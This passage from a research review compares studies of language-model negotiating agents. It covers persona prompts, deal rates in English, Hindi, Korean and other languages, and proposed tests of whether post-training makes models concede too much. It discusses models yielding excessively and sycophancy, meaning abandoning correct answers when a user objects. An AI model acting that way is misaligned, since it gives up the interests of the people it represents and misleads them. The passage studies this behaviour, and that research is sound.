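The disagreeable agents moved away from their opening offers about as readily as the others, but they almost never accepted an offer. The prompt mainly changed their willingness to close a deal, which was separate from how quickly they conceded. A word such as "uncooperative" is also close to an instruction not to agree. When the researchers described the traits in more neutral words, the effect shrank, and the remaining effect differed between models.

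*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) reports that the style labels "cooperative", "balanced" and "competitive" produced statistically indistinguishable strategies. In the paper's human data, personality traits were almost unrelated to negotiating strategy, with no correlation above 0.07. If that holds more widely, a model that bargains very differently when told it is disagreeable is not reproducing how disagreeable people bargain, and may instead be following the ordinary meaning of the word.

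Such experiments don't rule out a disposition to concede, because post-training also teaches models to follow instructions. A model could concede by default and still bargain harshly when told to. A better test of whether the default is stable is to change something other than the goal or the requested attitude.

### The same negotiation in another language

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made such a change by running the games of Bianchi and colleagues in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. They tested four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They kept the rules in English and added only an instruction to speak and bargain in a particular language.

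In the ultimatum game, the acceptance rate was 93.1% in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The first player offered about 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. In the price negotiation, however, sellers took between 36% and 41% of the surplus in every language, and the differences were not statistically significant. These models divided the gains fairly consistently across languages, although how they reached a deal varied.

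*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) found a much larger difference in a newer model. In the study, two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiated over 12 second-hand listings in English and Korean. Buyers opened at almost the same prices in both languages, but sellers conceded more in Korean, by 35% of the distance between the two sides' target prices. The two sides reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones.

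These researchers translated the negotiating instructions as well as the conversation, so a Korean instruction to be headstrong may be milder than the English one. However, the difference was largest for buyers with no personality instruction, whose deal rate rose from 25.0% to 73.6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, the sellers again conceded more in Korean, but by only 12% of the distance between the targets. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used just 12 listings and one main model, and the results are not evidence of how Korean speakers negotiate.

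The English results also show that the way a prompt states a limit can greatly affect the outcome. Each agent received a private target price but no reservation price. When the seller was in no hurry and the buyer had no personality instruction, only 4 of 36 negotiations ended in a deal. In 28 of the 32 failures, the buyer walked away after treating its target as a hard limit. Buyers who were told to be cooperative reached a deal in all 36 negotiations, at prices 94% of the way from their own target to the seller's.

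Without any instruction about attitude, Gemini's buyers refused most deals. In the earlier experiment by Takenami and colleagues, which also used targets for second-hand goods, GPT-4o's buyers by default paid prices 73% of the way to the seller's target. The experiments used different models and prompts, and either could explain the different results, but together the results show that assistants don't all share a strong tendency to concede. Individual models could still have stable tendencies, as Zhang and colleagues' work suggests.

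### Before and after post-training

None of these studies compares a text-prediction model with its own post-trained version, so they can't show whether post-training causes over-concession. The "untrained" Qwen and Gemma models had both already been trained as assistants. The experiments show that further training can change how a model concedes, but not that earlier training made it concede.

Some developers of open models publish versions from before and after post-training, so researchers could compare how often each concedes. The main difficulty is that the earlier version, trained only to predict text, does not reliably follow instructions such as "pay no more than 160". An experimenter could show both versions the same unfinished negotiation, with the limits stated, and measure how likely each is to continue with an acceptance, a small concession or a refusal. The unfinished negotiation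 would suggest a style of bargaining, so the experimenter would need matched sets of tough and soft examples. If post-training made models more yielding, the post-trained version should concede more often than the earlier one in both sets.

Even a clear difference would not show which part of post-training caused it. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on different rewards and then have each copy bargain against the same scripted opponent. For instance, one copy could be rewarded for giving answers people prefer and another for solving problems correctly.

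These studies also do not measure sycophancy in the models whose concessions they report. A test could count how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, and how often it improves its offer when an opponent does the same. Comparing different models this way could mislead, because newer models may be both less sycophantic and better at bargaining for unrelated reasons. Comparing successive versions of one model saved during post-training would be more reliable. If the two rates rose together across those versions, that would be much better evidence for the agreeableness explanation than any experiment on negotiation alone.
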